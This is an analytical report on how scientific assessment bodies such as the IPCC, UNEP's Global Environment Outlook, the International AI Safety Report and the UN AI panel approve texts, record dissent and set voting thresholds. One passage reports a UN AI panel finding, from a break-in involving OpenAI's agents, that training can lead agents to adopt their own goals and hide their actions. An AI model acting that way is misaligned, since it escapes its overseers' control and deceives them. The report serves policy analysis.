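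Governments can also notice problems that authors miss. For the second assessment, economists had put a higher value on a statistical life in rich countries than in poor ones. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the working group needed an extra session to finish its summary. Hughes mentions this as a case where authors did not see how their text looked to outsiders. The method was common in economics, but it rested on a moral judgement that peer reviewers from the same discipline were unlikely to question. Many delegates have also negotiated climate agreements, and they are quick to correct authors who describe those agreements wrongly.

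A government can approve a report and still decline to support it soon afterwards. In October 2018, the IPCC approved the summary of its special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Because the conference also works by consensus, they could keep the word out of its decision without showing that any sentence in the report was wrong.

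A text can also influence negotiations without line-by-line approval. The fourth assessment included a box on how rich and poor countries might share emission cuts, in a chapter that governments had accepted only as part of the full report. Negotiators at the 2007 climate conference in Bali rejected the box's approach, but it still shaped their discussions.

### How the Global Environment Outlook lost its summary

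The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published the Global Environment Outlook since 1997, now about every six years. It covers climate, biodiversity, land and pollution together, so it is closer in scope to a panel on many risks than the IPCC is. The seventh edition, published in December 2025, was the first without a summary for policymakers that governments had negotiated.

Governments had plenty of time to study its contents before the approval meeting. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* (2025) gives the timetable. A meeting of governments, experts and other participants adopted the procedures in September 2022, and the scope of the report followed a month later. The assessment involved some 287 experts from 82 countries and more than 800 reviewers. Governments reviewed drafts of the summary from November 2024 to January 2025 and again from August to October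 2025. The approval meeting took place in person in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October.

The fullest account of the objections comes from eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an Agence France-Presse story whose reporter saw minutes of the meeting. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. The summary needed consensus, which the countries had not reached after five days.

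The United States was absent for most of the week. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report and had earlier chaired both the IPCC and the biodiversity platform, told the Associated Press that American officials joined only on the last day and "said they didn't agree with anything in the report" (Webber, 2025, *UN says world must jointly tackle issues of climate change, pollution*). He told the BBC that they joined by teleconference (The Energy Mix, 2026, *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*). Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, also said that the United States had been quiet until the end.

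The United States shares the blame with other countries. *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025* (Kosolapova, Allan and colleagues, 2026) also names Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, although it relies on a press report for this. The American statement came too late for the meeting to seek a compromise, but the others had attended all week and the meeting had still not reached agreement on fossil fuels.

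The IPCC plenary would probably have deleted the disputed passages and approved the rest. According to The Energy Mix, the scientists in Nairobi were unwilling to change their findings. Watson said that the American objections covered climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. Every government would have supported a summary without those subjects, but it would have contained very little, so the scientists were right to refuse, even though they lost the summary as a result.

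*We need stronger international cooperation, not less*, an interview published by CDE, a research centre at the University of Bern, argues that consensus lets a few delegations block a text through "procedural rather than evidential objections". That describes the American intervention fairly well, but it is only partly true of the dispute over fossil fuels. Science can establish that burning coal warms the planet, but whether governments should phase out coal is a policy decision, even if the science strongly supports doing so. The IPCC tries to keep its summaries neutral on such decisions. The Outlook's scoping document, by contrast, called for practical guidance on developing and adopting policies, which made the report more useful but also gave governments more to object to.

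Many governments defended the scientists. Speaking also for 28 other countries, the United Kingdom read a statement in which it criticised "diversion attempts" and insisted that science was not negotiable. Andersen called the outcome regrettable and hoped it would not set a precedent for other bodies, but defended every country's right to dissent.

UNEP launched the report on 9 December at the UN Environment Assembly, its governing body. The 1,240-page report came with an executive summary and a set of key messages, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub. Kosolapova and colleagues argue that the missing summary would have been more technical and detailed than these, and that policymakers will find it harder to act on the science without a summary that governments have agreed on.

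When governments fail to agree on a summary, they can still be arguing months later about whether to acknowledge the report, as happened at the Assembly. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), delegates could not agree on how to mention the report in the decision on UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029, so they left it out. A ministerial declaration welcomed the report's launch, but Iran kept its reservations about the report. Switzerland, speaking for 58 countries, regretted the challenges to the science and called for scientific work free of political and financial interference.

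### Contested findings about catastrophes

The finding that fossil fuels cause most global warming is among the best established in environmental science, but this did not protect the passages about phasing them out. Hughes finds the same pattern in the IPCC, where governments object to whatever could hurt them in climate negotiations. The passages most at risk are therefore those that identify who causes a danger or who should pay to reduce it, however certain the science is.

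For a panel on catastrophic risk, the difficulty of line-by-line approval would vary greatly by subject. Nobody profits from asteroids, so a summary on them might pass in a day. A summary on nuclear war would have to discuss the arsenals of nine states. One on AI would have to say which kinds of systems are most dangerous, and the governments whose companies build them would read it closely.

Findings about low-probability disasters are the easiest to lose during line-by-line approval, because their uncertainty gives governments a reason to object. Suppose a draft report on engineered pandemics states, with low confidence, that an outbreak could kill more than a tenth of humanity. A government that dislikes the sentence can propose deleting it because the evidence is thin, and the report's authors would have to agree that it is. They could still argue that an honest summary should include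 even a small chance of so many deaths, but that is a judgment about what matters, and their special authority in the room covers only what the research supports.

In climate sessions, the Caribbean states resist some of this pressure because their survival depends on the outcome. It is less clear which countries would do the same for AI or engineered viruses. Every country would suffer in a catastrophe, but few see the risk as their particular problem, and countries without a large technology sector may have no one to send who can argue about the details.

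The Outlook's failure is a single case, from a year when the United States was withdrawing from much of the UN's environmental work, and IPCC governments have been approving summaries for more than three decades. A new panel should still decide before its first session what it will publish if the session fails. It could let the authors issue their own summary, clearly marked as not approved by governments, and publish every deleted passage beside the approved text with the names of the governments that objected. Bressler and Alstott's panel could do the same with lines that fail to win enough votes. Some governments would object less if they knew they would be named, though the American statement in Nairobi suggests that others would welcome it.

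## Can a report carry weight without government approval?

Governments have no vote on the text of the International AI Safety Report, the UN AI panel's reports, or the assessments that experts write for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. A dispute like the one that left the Global Environment Outlook without a summary could not block any of these texts. The usual objection is that governments will ignore a report they had no part in. Oweke warns that cutting scientists off from governments completely can make their findings irrelevant to policymakers. The ozone treaty is the best test of this objection because governments have been making decisions under it for more than three decades, while the two AI efforts are too new to have much of a record.

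### A chair with the final word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first AI Safety Report. The chair decides what the report covers, picks the writers and has the final say on its content and wording. Countries that attended the Bletchley summit nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which then had 31 national representatives and one from the UN.

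Suppose a nominee thinks a draft exaggerates the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The panel meets at least twice during the writing, and the nominee can object at those meetings. The secretariat collects the comments, and the chair tries to bring the panel to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The nominee then sees a near-final version and can ask for the differing view to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

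The IPCC can also record a government's dissent, but it normally leaves a disputed sentence out until delegates resolve the dispute. The AI Safety Report keeps a disputed sentence unless the chair removes it. An IPCC delegate can concede one line in return for a change to another, whereas a nominee to the AI Safety Report has nothing to offer in exchange for a change.

The obvious weakness is that so much depends on one person, the chair. The principles do not specify who appoints or can replace the chair, and they provide no way to appeal the chair's decisions. If any government has special influence, it is the British one. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, and under the 2024 rules the secretariat advises the chair on choosing writers and making the text suitable for policymakers.

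Those rules covered only the first report, published in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. In the second edition, the writers share the chair's discretion over the content, at least formally. Bengio and colleagues do not mention footnotes for dissent in their account of the review process. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The government nominees then read a consolidated draft, as did senior academics, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers used the comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee had no more formal power over the text than a reviewer from OpenAI.

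The second edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. This was partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. In the IPCC, member governments would have had to agree to such a change.

Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries that nominated advisers to the second edition, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Kenya, Rwanda and Chile. The United States is not among them, although it could have nominated someone under the 2024 rules because it attended the Bletchley summit.

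A lack of government approval could not delay the report, but it may well limit its effect. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers.

The countries that did take part risked little by joining, because an adviser's comments do not commit the adviser's government to any finding. This probably made it easier to get China and the United Kingdom onto the same panel, but it also means that nobody can later remind a government that it approved the text.

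### No published rules on disagreement

The UN AI panel has 40 members with equal standing, so it cannot leave disputes to a single chair unless the members agree. The founding resolution sets no voting rule, quorum or procedure for dissent. The UN states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", but UN staff help with the writing. For the preliminary report of July 2026, nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. Those three answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration.

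The panel describes that report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues paraphrase this as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger claim, because the original wording leaves open whether anyone objected to anything. "Broad consensus" could mean that 39 members accepted a finding or that 28 did, and readers cannot tell which findings, if any, members disputed.

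Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. This is partly fair. The report has a section on unanswered questions and disputes in the research literature, such as whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, and how far AI raises the risk that someone deliberately causes a pandemic. But it leaves out the members' own disagreements, and 40 people whose fields range from machine learning to children's rights must have had some.

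When no outsider has to approve its text, the panel can go beyond its remit. It is not supposed to prescribe policy, yet in its report it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The United States, which thinks the UN should have no role in this area, would have objected immediately. A line-by-line approval session would probably have removed that sentence, but also several more useful ones.

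The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published its procedure for handling disagreements, almost ten months after the British delegate asked its members to do so. The website that hosts its *Preliminary Report* has pages for the members, a timeline, common questions and resources, but none for rules of procedure. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking what threshold counts as consensus and how the panel treats minority positions.

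A single page of rules would be enough, stating how many members must support a finding, how the others can have their view printed, and who decides when time runs out. The last rule matters most for the thematic briefs, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes quickly. In its first brief, on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Governments would take this finding more seriously if they knew that all 40 members, including those who work for AI companies, had accepted it.

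### What the negotiators wanted

The panel's distance from governments was a compromise. Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel through what Oweke calls a "tenuous link", but only on administration and governance. The richer countries "fervently opposed" even that.

On this account, the developing countries asked to give guidance on the panel's administration, which is far less power than governments have in the IPCC, where they can veto individual sentences. Their request is understandable, because a country with no large AI companies and few well-known laboratories has few other ways to get its concerns onto the panel's agenda.

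The June 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) gave governments one session a year to question the panel's co-chairs, and the final resolution allows up to two. The UN General Assembly also kept a much stronger power. When it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, it may decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The review is due in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. Although governments cannot edit the panel's reports, they can therefore still change or close the panel. This gives members who want it to survive a reason to avoid offending influential states, and such pressure leaves no deleted paragraphs as evidence.

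The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a more open form of political control. Under the proposal, an Advisory Council could amend the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each change, and would then approve the whole text by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds. The arrangement was meant to encourage political buy-in, and the Initiative argued that it suited a panel whose subject goes well beyond that of a traditional scientific body. But a broader subject also gives a council more wording to dispute, and a yearly report leaves little time for disputes. The resolution does not include such a council.

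### The ozone panels

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels beforehand. One of the three current panels assesses the state of the ozone layer, another assesses how ozone loss affects health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and their cost.

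Governments endorse the co-chairs of the first two panels, who then recruit the authors. Governments also nominate and appoint the members of the technology panel, usually for four years. Specialist committees under that panel include many engineers from industry, because people who make refrigerators or fire extinguishers know whether a substitute works. Members serve in a personal capacity.

The experts settle the text themselves. For the scientific assessment, authors draft the chapters and outside scientists review them. Authors and reviewers then meet for several days to resolve the remaining points and write the executive summary. This can be as laborious as an IPCC session, but everyone takes part as a scientist. The technology panel works by consensus, and its terms of reference require its reports to reflect minority views.

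Governments receive the finished reports and question the co-chairs at a yearly working meeting. They often ask for supplementary analysis, which the panels provide in time for the next decision. The governments then negotiate their response in a separate document.

| | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | Ozone technology panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments |
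| Who settles a dispute over the text | The chair, under the 2024 rules | No published rule | The panel, by consensus |
| What happens to dissent | A footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | No published rule | The report must reflect it |
| How governments respond | Their nominees comment on drafts | They question the co-chairs | They ask questions and request further analysis |

Governments have used these reports from the beginning. The 1987 treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. The first assessments appeared in 1989. The scientists, whose co-chairs included Robert Watson, found that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country complied. The technology experts found that much deeper cuts were feasible. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end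 CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they brought the date forward to 1996.

Governments also rely on the technology panel for regular work. It evaluates countries' requests to keep using a banned chemical where no substitute exists, and every three years it estimates how much money the treaty's fund for developing countries will need. When researchers discovered in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 were rising despite a worldwide ban, governments asked the panels to investigate the causes. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

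The claim that governments ignore reports they have not approved is false for the ozone treaty. These governments had a stake in the reports without having to approve the wording, because they had asked the questions, appointed the experts, and needed the answers for a decision with a set date.

### Was ozone simply an easier subject?

Ozone depletion was in many ways an easy problem for governments to act on. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 its fund helped developing countries pay to replace CFCs. Scientists could also measure chlorine in the air without asking the producers for data. Governments might therefore have acted on any competent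 report, whatever procedure produced it.

Harder cases under the same treaty help separate the two effects, because the panels and their procedures stayed much the same while the subject changed. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that also destroys ozone, and some American strawberry and tomato growers insisted they had no good substitute. The technology panel's specialists assessed the requests for exemptions, but in 2003 governments could not agree on how much to allow and had to call an extraordinary meeting for March 2004.

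Agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) took even longer. HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed controlling them under the treaty in 2009. India, Saudi Arabia and others resisted, partly because air conditioning in hot countries depended on HFCs, and governments did not reach agreement until 2016, in Kigali.

The subject matter therefore explains much of the ozone treaty's early speed. But governments relied on the same experts even while they disagreed about costs and obligations, so these disputes do not support the claim that unapproved reports get ignored. During the years of argument over HFCs, governments kept asking the technology panel for more analysis of the alternatives, and the panel's work informed the agreement they eventually reached.

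Approval does not guarantee that a report will be used, either. Four governments refused to welcome the IPCC's report on 1.5°C after it had been approved. A stricter test would compare two bodies that cover the same subject for the same governments, one with approval and one without, but no such pair exists. The ozone record is still enough to show that a report can influence decisions without line-by-line approval, though not how much influence approval would have added.

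### The record of the AI reports so far

The evidence that the AI Safety Report carries weight mostly shows that governments have paid attention to it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to stress fair access to computing power and data for the Global South. A foreword lets a government add its own emphasis without altering the scientists' text, which makes it an easier alternative to negotiating a summary. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* presents the findings and names the country's representative on the advisory panel. None of these examples shows that the report changed a government's decision.

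The UN panel's preliminary report cites the AI Safety Report several times. This too is weak evidence of the latter's standing with governments, because UN panel members besides Bengio were involved in the AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to its second edition.

The UN panel has one advantage over the AI Safety Report, because it must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a fixed event on the calendar of all UN members. The first presentation was rushed. The panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. A small ministry had less than a week to read it, possibly in a foreign language. If few delegations used it well, it would be unfair to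 blame the lack of government approval.

The Dialogue also had no decision to make. It ended with a summary by its co-chairs, who noted that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next one, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, should be a better test. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to use the panel's work as a guide. An agreed text that takes up problems the panel identified, in terms that some governments would not have chosen themselves, would be evidence of the panel's influence.

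Governments could make the panel's reports more likely to carry weight by asking it specific questions before they negotiate, as happens under the ozone treaty. For example, they could ask which kinds of incident reporting would have given early warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

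## What share of votes should a decision need?

If governments vote on a report, the body's founders have to decide how many must agree and which governments to count. The counting rule can change the result as much as the threshold, though most of the argument is usually about the threshold. Bressler and Alstott ask for 90 per cent but leave partly open which governments count.

### How many votes can stop a decision

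A blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. If a body counts N votes and a proposal needs Y of them, the blocking minority is N − Y + 1.

Suppose a decision needs at least 90 per cent of the votes. If all 193 members of the UN vote, 174 must approve and 20 can block. If only 60 vote and the body counts only their votes, 54 can approve a text and 7 can block it.

| Rule | Needed if 193 vote | Can block | Needed if 60 vote | Can block |
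|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 1 | No objection | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 174 | 20 | 54 | 7 |
| Two thirds | 129 | 65 | 40 | 21 |
| Simple majority | 97 | 97 | 31 | 30 |

Turnout can decide whether a minority can block a report. Under a 90 per cent rule, blocking takes 20 votes if all 193 members vote, but only seven if 60 do. The nine states with nuclear weapons could therefore not block a report on nuclear war at full turnout, but they could if they were all among only 60 voters. Governments that feel strongly about a text are the most likely to vote, so low turnout helps them. The European Union's 27 members could block a report even at full turnout.

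The 90 per cent rule requires nine supporters for every opponent. If abstentions don't count, persuading one opponent to abstain helps as much as finding nine new supporters. Under a two-thirds rule, it helps only as much as finding two. Authors who need 90 per cent will often find it easier to soften a line until its opponents abstain than to look for more votes, so the rule keeps much of the bargaining that happens under consensus.

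### What to do about missing votes

UN bodies commonly count only members "present and voting". Draft UN rules for a treaty conference define these as members that are in the room and vote for or against. Members that abstain count as not voting.

When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, 117 governments voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 members did not vote.

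| Governments counted | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Those voting for or against | 98 per cent |
| Those two groups and the abstainers | 97 per cent |
| All 193 members | 61 per cent |

Under a silence procedure, which counts silence as consent, support for the appointment would have been 99 per cent. If the appointment had needed votes from 90 per cent of all members, it would have fallen 57 votes short, although only two governments opposed it. It would also have fallen 12 votes short of two thirds of all members.

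Some of the 72 may have been unable to vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. If a decision needs a share of all members, a government that has lost its vote over unpaid dues has the same effect on the result as one that votes no.

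The same percentage of votes cast can also represent very different numbers of supporting governments. The pandemic declaration of October 2026 passed by 153 votes to 3, which is again 98 per cent, but 36 more governments voted for it than for the AI panel's members.

Requiring a share of all members, present or not, is close to unworkable for a body open to every state. Only about 120 of the IPCC's 195 members attend a typical plenary, so even a unanimous vote there would fall short of two thirds of the membership. But if only the votes cast count, a few dozen governments could endorse a report on behalf of the world.

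The founders of the International Criminal Court dealt with this by adding a quorum. Its member states decide matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting, but an absolute majority of the members must take part. However, opponents can defeat a proposal by staying away to keep turnout below the quorum. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour avoids this problem. A panel with 193 members could require 90 per cent of the votes cast and at least 97 votes in favour. The AI panel's appointment would have passed under this rule, but a text with 54 supporters out of 60 would have failed.

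### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of how to choose a threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a rule before knowing which decisions will come up. A higher threshold makes it less likely that others will outvote that person and impose a harmful decision. Buchanan and Tullock call the expected harm from such decisions the external cost, and it reaches zero under unanimity, because then the person can veto anything. But a higher threshold also means that decisions take more time and bargaining. The increase is steep near unanimity, because each of the last few holdouts can demand concessions in return for agreeing.

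Let k be the number of people who must agree, E(k) the external cost and D(k) the decision cost. The best rule is the k that minimises E(k) + D(k). One half has no special status in the theory, and the best k varies with the kind of decision.

Most decisions by an assessment body do fairly little harm to the governments that lose the vote. A government outvoted on a finding takes on no new legal duty and can still say that it disagrees. The harm is greater when the text recommends a policy or identifies who caused a problem, since other governments will quote it in negotiations. On this reasoning, findings can have a lower voting threshold than recommendations, and both can have a lower one than a treaty.

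Requiring consensus can make decisions very hard to reach. This requirement left the Global Environment Outlook without a negotiated summary, and it has kept the IPCC from agreeing on its timetable over six in-person meetings and one online meeting.

A vote could probably have settled the timetable, but a threshold alone would not have been enough because there were more than two options. According to Bomzan, four timetables were still under consideration, with the last of the three reports due in September 2028, October 2028, February 2029 or July 2029. Suppose each government has a favourite date and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes between pairs of options will then lead to the one the median government prefers. A two-thirds rule could fail to select any of the four, because more than a third of governments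 might oppose each one.

Governments that lost a vote could still cause trouble. For example, a large donor that disliked the schedule could give the IPCC less money. Consensus is slow partly because members have to deal with such threats before they decide.

Buchanan and Tullock's account omits a loss that matters more for catastrophic risks than for most subjects. They set the external cost of unanimity at zero because nobody has to live with a decision they rejected, but a government that wants a warning published also loses when another government vetoes it. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae accounted for this loss by assuming that a person is equally unhappy when a proposal they oppose passes and when one they support fails. On that assumption, if each member is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, members can expect to lose least often under simple majority.

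Whether the two losses are equal depends on the sentence. If a true warning about an engineered virus never reaches health ministries, the harm could be far greater than that of publishing an embarrassing paragraph. A false alarm also does harm, because governments may take the next warning less seriously. But a false alarm would have to be very damaging to justify letting a single government stop a warning that the evidence supports.

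### Do more voters get closer to the truth?

Buchanan and Tullock treat voting as a way to settle conflicts of interest. An older theory treats it as a way to find out what is true, and this seems closer to what a scientific body needs.

The Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of them correct. Each of the group's n members (n is odd) independently picks the correct answer with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. If p is above one half, this chance rises towards certainty as the group grows. With p at 60 per cent, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 90 per cent in a group of 41, and more than 99 per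 cent in a group of 193. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group.

High thresholds often reject true sentences in this model. Suppose 193 delegates vote on a true sentence under a rule that requires 90 per cent approval, or at least 174 votes. Even if each delegate judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time, its chance of passing is only a little better than even. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, it has practically no chance, although it would almost always pass under a simple majority rule. The 90 per cent rule keeps out false sentences, but with this many independent voters a simple majority keeps out nearly all of them too.

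However, delegates are not independent, because many coordinate through regional groups and negotiating blocs. If the 193 delegates voted as five equal blocs, each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only about 68 per cent of the time, and most of the benefit of the extra voters would be lost.

Condorcet also assumed that people vote for what their own evidence suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped this assumption in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) and found that a jury that must be unanimous can make worse decisions than one that needs only a majority.

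Their argument applies to panels as well as juries. Suppose 12 members must decide whether to endorse a sentence that is as likely to be true as false. Each has private evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each thinks endorsing a false sentence is as bad as rejecting a true one. One member's evidence suggests that the sentence is false. Under unanimity, her vote changes the result only if the other 11 all approve. In that case the sentence is probably true, so she should disregard her own evidence and approve it too. But the others reason in the same way, so their approval is much weaker evidence than it looks.

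If all 12 members must approve a sentence, and each votes in the best way given how the others vote, a member whose evidence suggests the sentence is false still approves it about 81 per cent of the time. The group then endorses a false sentence about 14 per cent of the time and rejects a true one about 37 per cent of the time. If seven votes were enough, members could follow their own evidence, and the group would endorse a false sentence about 0.4 per cent of the time and reject a true one about 2 per cent.

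Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that, under unanimity, the chance of endorsing a false sentence does not fall towards zero as the group grows. Under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, including 90 per cent, the chances of both errors do shrink towards zero, because strategic voters adjust to the rule. So in their model 90 per cent is a far better rule than unanimity, at least in a big group, and it avoids the problem it has when everyone votes sincerely.

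Experiments support only part of the theory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave them private clues about which of two possible states was true. Under unanimity, many voted against their own clue, much as the theory predicts. But groups made the mistake equivalent to convicting an innocent person less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Peter Coughlan (2000) showed that the problem can disappear if jurors who want the same outcome take a non-binding poll first, since they can then share what they know. Bressler and Alstott's trial vote on recommendations could serve the same purpose for a panel if the delegates wanted the same outcome.

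The assumption that members vote for what they believe is true fails most seriously, because governments often don't. A delegate from an oil exporter may be certain that a sentence about fossil fuels is true and still vote against it. Adding more such delegates does not bring the group closer to the truth. Delegates also don't each arrive with their own evidence. They all read the same draft, which already brings the research together, and a delegate with no training in the subject may have little to add.

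Consensus among governments also usually errs by keeping true sentences out of the summary, because a government with something to lose has a strong reason to object. Feddersen and Pesendorfer worried about the opposite error, in which jurors approve too readily because each relies on the others.

The jury models fit a vote among scientists better. The 40 members of the UN's AI panel have knowledge from different fields and, one hopes, mostly want the report to be right. But they have read many of the same papers, so their votes contain less information than 40 independent judgements would.

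### The Oxford proposal

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) contains the most detailed alternative to the IPCC's consensus rule. It proposes an Advisory Council meant to give governments some power over the panel's report without letting any one of them delay it.

The General Assembly would elect 40 states to the council for three-year terms. Each region might get three or four seats, with the rest open to all, and governments would be expected to keep the leading AI countries on the council. The council would meet three times a year. It would approve the annual report and the Secretary-General's proposed list of experts, and might also deal with the budget.

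An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people without direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report, drawing on reports from four working groups. These groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Committee members would have to reach consensus on the text, but they would also be expected to include every credible position, so they could agree on a sentence that describes a dispute without settling it.

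Any state on the council could state its disagreement in a footnote, much as a state can attach a reservation to a treaty. Two thirds of the council would have to agree to change the wording, or to approve the whole report if consensus failed. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed.

Morse and colleagues depart from the IPCC's consensus rule mainly because they think a panel that reports every year cannot wait for consensus. They also point out that the UN General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency require a two-thirds majority for important matters.

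When 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27, so 14 states can block a decision. This protects the scientists when states vote on amendments, because 14 can keep a sentence as the experts wrote it, but it works against them in the final vote, when the same number can refuse the report.

The second power weakens the first. Suppose 20 states want to delete a paragraph on the dangers of releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. They are seven votes short, but they have more than enough votes to reject the whole report, so they can tell the other 20 to choose between a report without the paragraph and no report. If seven of those 20 give in, the paragraph is deleted. A group of 14 could make the same threat, though it would have to win over 13 others.

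Morse and colleagues describe the experts' text as "the default for adoption", which might mean that it stands even if the final vote fails, in which case that vote would decide nothing. Otherwise, the text is a default only when amendments are considered. The simplest fix would be to drop the final vote and publish the report with whatever amendments and footnotes the council had agreed on. States that disliked the report could still say so, but could no longer threaten to block it.

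Even if the council refused to approve the annual report, most of the evidence would have been public before the council saw it. The working groups would publish their half-yearly reports as preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them, without a council vote.

The proposal also leaves out how to treat missing votes. If 30 of the 40 states voted and the council ignored the others, 20 could rewrite a sentence and 11 could block the change. The result would also depend on which states were elected to the council. The Group of 77 has 134 members. If it won seats in proportion to its numbers, it would have about 28, one more than it needs to amend the text by itself. Its members are varied and would seldom vote together on AI, but the richer countries in the negotiations would have noticed the figure.

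IPCC authors can reject wording that the evidence does not support. The oddest omission in the Oxford rules is that they give experts no such power. If 27 states voted to put a false statement into the report, the experts could neither block it nor object in a footnote. The council could fix this by marking every passage it had changed and printing the original beside it.

### The chemicals panel and its missing vote

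The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution was meant to do for pollution what the IPCC does for climate change. When governments created it, they argued about whether to allow a vote if consensus failed. They met in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025 to finish its founding document. At the start, UNEP's Inger Andersen urged them to settle the choice between voting and consensus quickly, because doing so might help resolve other issues.

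Almost everyone wanted consensus as the normal rule, but they disagreed about what should happen if every effort to reach it failed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) gives the arguments. Supporters of a last-resort vote said it would let the panel keep working through a long stalemate and stop governments from using consensus as a veto. Many delegates refused to allow votes on matters of substance. One said voting on science would undermine the panel's legitimacy, and others wanted the panel to speak with one voice.

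An informal group worked out a compromise overnight. The panel would decide matters of substance by consensus "unless otherwise provided for by the rules of procedure", but it could vote on matters of procedure. Changing the rules would also require consensus.

The last of these rules leaves little room for the exceptions that the wording appears to allow. Once the rules are in force, anyone who wants to add an exception for some kind of substantive decision needs the agreement of every government that opposes voting. Russia and Brazil welcomed the outcome. Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that giving up the vote might "come back to haunt delegates" when they had to get the panel's work approved on time.

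When 127 members met in Geneva in February 2026 for the panel's first plenary, they could not agree to adopt the draft rules of procedure. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), the three rules on decision-making stayed the same, but the panel did not use the ones on consensus or voting during the meeting. By Friday, members had agreed on 12 of the 50 rules in their second reading.

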